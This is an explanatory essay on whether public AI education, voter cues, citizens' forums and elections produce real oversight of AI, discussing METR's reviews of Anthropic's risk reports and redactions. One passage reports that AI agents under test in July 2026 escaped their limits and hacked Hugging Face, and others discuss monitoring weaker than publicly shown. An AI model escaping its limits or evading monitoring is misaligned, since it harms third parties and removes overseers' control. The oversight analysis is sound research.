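Fifteen of the studies discussed here gave people a lesson, a game, a warning or something to read about AI. Five of them measured discernment in some form, by recording how people responded to both sound and faulty advice or prompts. Ayre and colleagues came close by comparing risky questions with safe ones, as did the study of model limitations, which compared people's trust with the model's real performance. The other eight recorded knowledge, confidence, approval, compliance or concern.

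None of the fifteen studies reported a civic act, such as a request for a record, a complaint to a regulator, an appeal or a letter to a representative. The share of studies that measure discernment is likely to be lower in research as a whole, because a search for evidence on judgment favors studies that measured it. In Biały and colleagues' review, nearly 60 per cent of the studies were surveys and only 12.4 per cent were survey experiments. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* examined 27 studies of AI training, 19 of which measured learners' reactions to the course, such as their satisfaction with it.

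One practical reason for the neglect of civic action is that few people ever complain to a regulator, so researchers need large samples to see a change. If 2 per cent of untaught people would challenge an unfair automated decision and a course raised that to 4 per cent, a trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Estonian study had 36 people in total. A government about to teach every pupil in the country could recruit enough people in a single town by starting the course at different times in different schools and offering pupils in every school a real AI decision to challenge.

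Until someone does this, a ministry can claim with some confidence that AI lessons raise test scores and self-assurance. The evidence that they help people catch AI's mistakes is weaker and depends on lessons that include practice. There is no direct evidence that they make citizens more likely to hold anyone to account.

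## What turns public understanding into oversight?

In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival insurance reform plans. The texts were long and technical, and insurers, trial lawyers and consumer groups backed different ones. Insurers alone spent more than $60 million on the campaign. Few voters can have studied all five, so if oversight requires well-taught citizens, the vote should have gone badly.

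For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994) surveyed 339 people in Los Angeles County about insurance measures on the ballot as they left the polls. Voters who knew little about the details of the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry opposed voted much like well-informed voters. Those who knew neither voted differently. The only measure to pass, Proposition 103, ordered cuts in premiums, and the industry had fought it.

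The industry's position was a cue, a simple piece of information that stands in for detailed knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that insurers oppose 90 per cent of the measures that would cut premiums and 20 per cent of those that would not. A voter who wants cheaper insurance starts at even odds that a plan would cut premiums. Learning that insurers oppose the plan multiplies those odds by 90/20, or 4.5, so the voter should now be about 82 per cent confident that it would cut premiums, without having read it. This works even if the insurers are dishonest, as long as their interests are predictable.

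According to Newswise (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that a reasoned choice requires the ability to predict the consequences of an action, not full information. If they are right, teaching every citizen how neural networks work is an inefficient way to produce oversight. It might be better to teach people whose advice to follow.

The evidence has weak points. Lupia's scoring gave voters credit for leaving a question blank, though a blank probably meant they did not know the answer. The study did not randomly assign voters to learn the industry's position, so those who knew it may have differed in other ways. Matching the votes of well-informed people is also a good result only if those people vote well. In a study of a later Californian measure, Proposition 7 on renewable energy, voters who knew the facts about it were no better than other voters at voting in line with their own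 preferences.

### When cues fail

The insurers' opposition was informative because everybody could guess what insurers wanted. The AI industry's aims are harder to guess. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and a co-founder of OpenAI, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its name does not mention AI, and it supported candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In the same article, Nick Penniman, founder of the reform group Issue One, paraphrases the industry's message as asking to be regulated, but not too much.

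Voters learn very little from companies' support for a particular bill if those companies praise regulation in general, just as listeners learn little from a promoter who calls almost every system safe.

A cue also fails when the people who give it do not know the answer. Specialists disagree, for example, about whether advanced AI will escape human control, so following one of them means choosing a side. Even a knowledgeable, independent adviser is useful only if they have been given access to the evidence.

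### Evidence the public cannot see

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is one such adviser. In the autumn of 2026 it reviewed what Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had told the public about the dangers of its systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

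Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, not because its safeguards were strong. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had taken an excellent course on AI and read the public version carefully would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

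METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, capabilities may advance faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power and let it interview staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

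The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report show why such omissions matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it did not show how close the company was to a factor of 2 or how unsure it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

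Anthropic told METR that the redacted material could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason for secrecy, since a faster race is part of what worries people about the findings. But it applies less obviously to sharing the material with a confidential reader than to publishing it. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

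Teaching could still help a little here, because readers can learn to ask who could have blocked a review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. In November METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A public that knows what is missing can press for someone trustworthy to see it. But the public still cannot judge the evidence itself and has to trust METR's conclusions. METR's willingness to disagree with the company that gave it access is a fairly good reason to trust them.

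### Citizens' forums on AI

Access lets people judge, but their judgment matters only if it reaches someone who can act on it. One channel is the deliberative forum, where citizens, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, discuss it and report their conclusions.

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and health researchers in Manchester used two citizens' juries to study the trade-off between accuracy and explanation in AI, since some systems predict well but cannot explain their predictions in terms a patient would follow. Each jury's 18 members questioned expert witnesses over five days, then voted on four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, choosing job applicants, and deciding which offenders should be offered rehabilitation instead of prosecution. In the two medical cases the jurors favoured accuracy over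 explanation. In the other two they valued explanation at least as highly as accuracy, partly because rejected applicants can learn from the reasons and because reasons help people spot bias.

This answer draws finer distinctions than general surveys of trust in AI can. Jurors treated the same technology differently depending on what a patient or an applicant could do with an explanation. The regulator could also use the answer, since the government had already asked it to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. It published the guidance in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The guidance, like the jurors' answer, made the kind of explanation depend on the setting, but it did not exempt hospitals from explaining their decisions, because data protection law covers them too.

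Belgium's panel had a weaker connection to any decision. While Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council in early 2024, its government brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to say what they wanted from AI in Europe. The presidency offered their conclusions as a contribution to the EU's priorities for the next five years, but no EU institution had to reply. Negotiators had already reached the political deal on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The leaders' agenda that followed in June 2024 treated AI mainly as an industry in which Europe should be strong.

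Companies have sponsored forums too. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions of chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read balanced briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Most participants in each country ended up thinking AI had had a positive impact, and most would let a chatbot draw on past conversations if users were told. Stanford's involvement makes the method credible, but Meta chose the subject, and a discussion of how chatbots should behave doesn't cover whether a company should release a particular model. Meta held another forum, on AI agents, in 2024. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a forum on agents sponsored by several companies, including Meta, Oracle and PayPal.

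Taiwan's digital ministry came closest to turning a forum's conclusions into law. In March 2024, when scammers were using AI-made videos of celebrities in online advertisements, the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers. It selected 447 volunteers who resembled the population, and they deliberated online in groups of about ten. They supported making platforms verify who had bought an advertisement and share liability for losses caused by unverified ones. In July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that put similar duties on large advertising platforms. The ministry had probably wanted such a law already, and the forum's organizers produced much of the publicity about it. Even so, the participants discussed a measure that lawmakers could adopt and had not yet decided on.

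| Forum | Participants | What the sponsor could do with the result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British juries, 2019 | 36 | Use it in guidance already planned | Guidance in 2020 made explanations depend on the setting |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 | Change its own chatbots, or ignore it | Published results, no binding commitment |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | Pass it to EU leaders, who owed no reply | A general agenda, after the deal on the AI Act |
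| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 | Propose a law | A law with similar duties within months |

A government can easily break a promise to listen to the public. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on the climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". Parliament then weakened or dropped many of them, and when the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. The German-speaking region of Belgium, by contrast, requires its parliament to respond. Since 2019 the region has had a permanent citizens' council that sets topics for assemblies chosen by lot. The parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations in public with the assembly's members, and must give reasons if it rejects one.

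The duty to give reasons is probably a more useful model for AI than a binding vote. A binding vote suits a question with two answers, such as whether to finish the Shin-Kori reactors in South Korea or open Austria's Zwentendorf plant. Rules for testing AI models need years of revision, and 60 people cannot write them in three weekends. But the same people can make a minister explain in public why a recommendation was unworkable, and journalists can then check the explanation.

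### Small, costly and open to steering

Critics object that such groups are too small to represent a country. In a random sample of 60 people, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points in either direction. For Meta's 1,545 participants it is about 2.5 points, or 5 within a single country. The actual uncertainty is larger, because people in the same discussion group influence one another. A vote of 33 to 27 in the Belgian panel is therefore not reliable evidence of what most Belgians want. The reasons people give are more reliable than the count. The British jurors' remark that a refused job applicant can learn from an explanation would be a good reason even if only one juror had made it.

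Cost is a weaker objection. The French climate convention cost more than €5 million, or over €30,000 per member. That is a lot per person compared with a school lesson, but the total is about 0.2% of what China spent on science popularization in 2024. However, hardly anyone outside a forum learns much from it, so forums can complement teaching but not replace it.

Critics worry most about steering, with reason, because whoever frames the question can strongly influence the answer. The British organizers presented the jurors with a trade-off in which the most accurate system gave no explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had argued that, for many high-stakes decisions based on structured records, models that people can understand perform about as well as ones they cannot. If she is right, the jurors who favoured accuracy in medicine may have accepted a trade-off that some hospitals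 do not face.

The sponsor also chooses the witnesses, the timetable and when to hold the event. The British board that ran *GM Nation?* reduced the sponsor's control by letting ordinary people set the agenda in advance. The South Korean committee let each side write its own chapter. A forum on AI could do both, and could also have the power to demand documents, which none of these forums had. Without that power, jurors who asked Anthropic how it monitors its models would receive the same public version as everyone else.

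### Pressure without lessons

People have often held the makers of automated systems to account without anyone teaching them to. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set A-level grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of teachers' predicted grades. Students protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm four days after the results came out. Probably few of the protesters understood the formula, but they could compare their grade with their teacher's prediction and see who was responsible.

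Courts can help when the harm is harder to see. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link official records and find people likely to commit benefit fraud. Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped its use, partly because the government would not reveal enough about how it worked for anyone to check it. A few lawyers and campaigners did the work, and most of the people SyRI had assessed did not need to understand risk models.

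Public pressure over AI grew a great deal in the United States in 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, identifies AI as a newly prominent issue in the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor article quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Hendrix's *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (2026) argues that candidates now have to take a position on AI.

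On 3 November, voters sided with limiting data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, in 40 of 41 local contests. They approved 27 measures against data centre development and defeated 13 in favour of it (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

These results resemble informed oversight of AI, and some of them are oversight of a kind. Voters had a formal way to act, and the results of most measures were binding. They also knew a good deal about what they were voting on. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists their worries as water, electricity, land and noise, all of which residents can observe or read about on a bill. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026)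 links the results to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. Like the Cumbrian farmers, these people had learned from experience and from one another.

Some of the measures were also quite selective. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would exceed 50 acres, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, requires financial guarantees from developers who want certain tax breaks. Several other Ohio towns banned only data centres above 25 megawatts. But 17 of the 27 successful measures were full or partial bans, and a town that bans every data centre doesn't have to judge which projects are well run. Opponents had often put the question on the ballot themselves, so the 41 places were not typical. But a Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, as reported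 in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

### What the votes were about

The votes are much weaker evidence of concern about what AI systems do. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that only 1 per cent of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Mills reports that some people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would increase surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard anger that the world was moving faster and slipping out of people's control, but not about any one thing AI was doing. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, likewise concludes that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

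Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had records favouring rapid adoption of AI. This does not show that voters punished them for it, because Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, and Republicans lost heavily everywhere. To tell whether they did, one would need to know how many similar Republicans with sceptical records kept their seats.

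The same poll that put AI last among voters' motives also found that voters wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, health insurers and drug companies. Californian voters used the insurance industry as a cue in a similar way. In South Carolina, a Republican senator who had taken $4.5 million from the AI industry lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements attacked "Data Center Darline". The money gave voters an easy guide to whose side the senator was on. Industry money is a reasonable guide to who will pay for a power line, but a poor guide to whether a law on testing AI models is any good, because AI companies disagree about such laws.

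Pressure over loss of control came from incidents, a researcher's resignation and a few attentive legislators, rather than from any curriculum. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits and hacked the platform Hugging Face. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to the AI minister demanding to know within two weeks whether British rules on reporting such incidents were adequate, and said the reply would be public (House of Commons, 2026). Byrne's committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing in October, and its proposed questions included whether safety tests before release should be compulsory (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). In Washington, a bipartisan safety bill owed much to an Anthropic researcher's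 resignation over fears that AI was getting out of control, according to sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Voters concerned about their electricity bills may still have strengthened this kind of scrutiny. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data centre capacity, which would slow AI development whatever the voters' reasons. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas, and ask how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read what METR could not publish. But voters care more about power lines than about how fast AI is improving itself, so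 a committee with limited time may focus on power lines.
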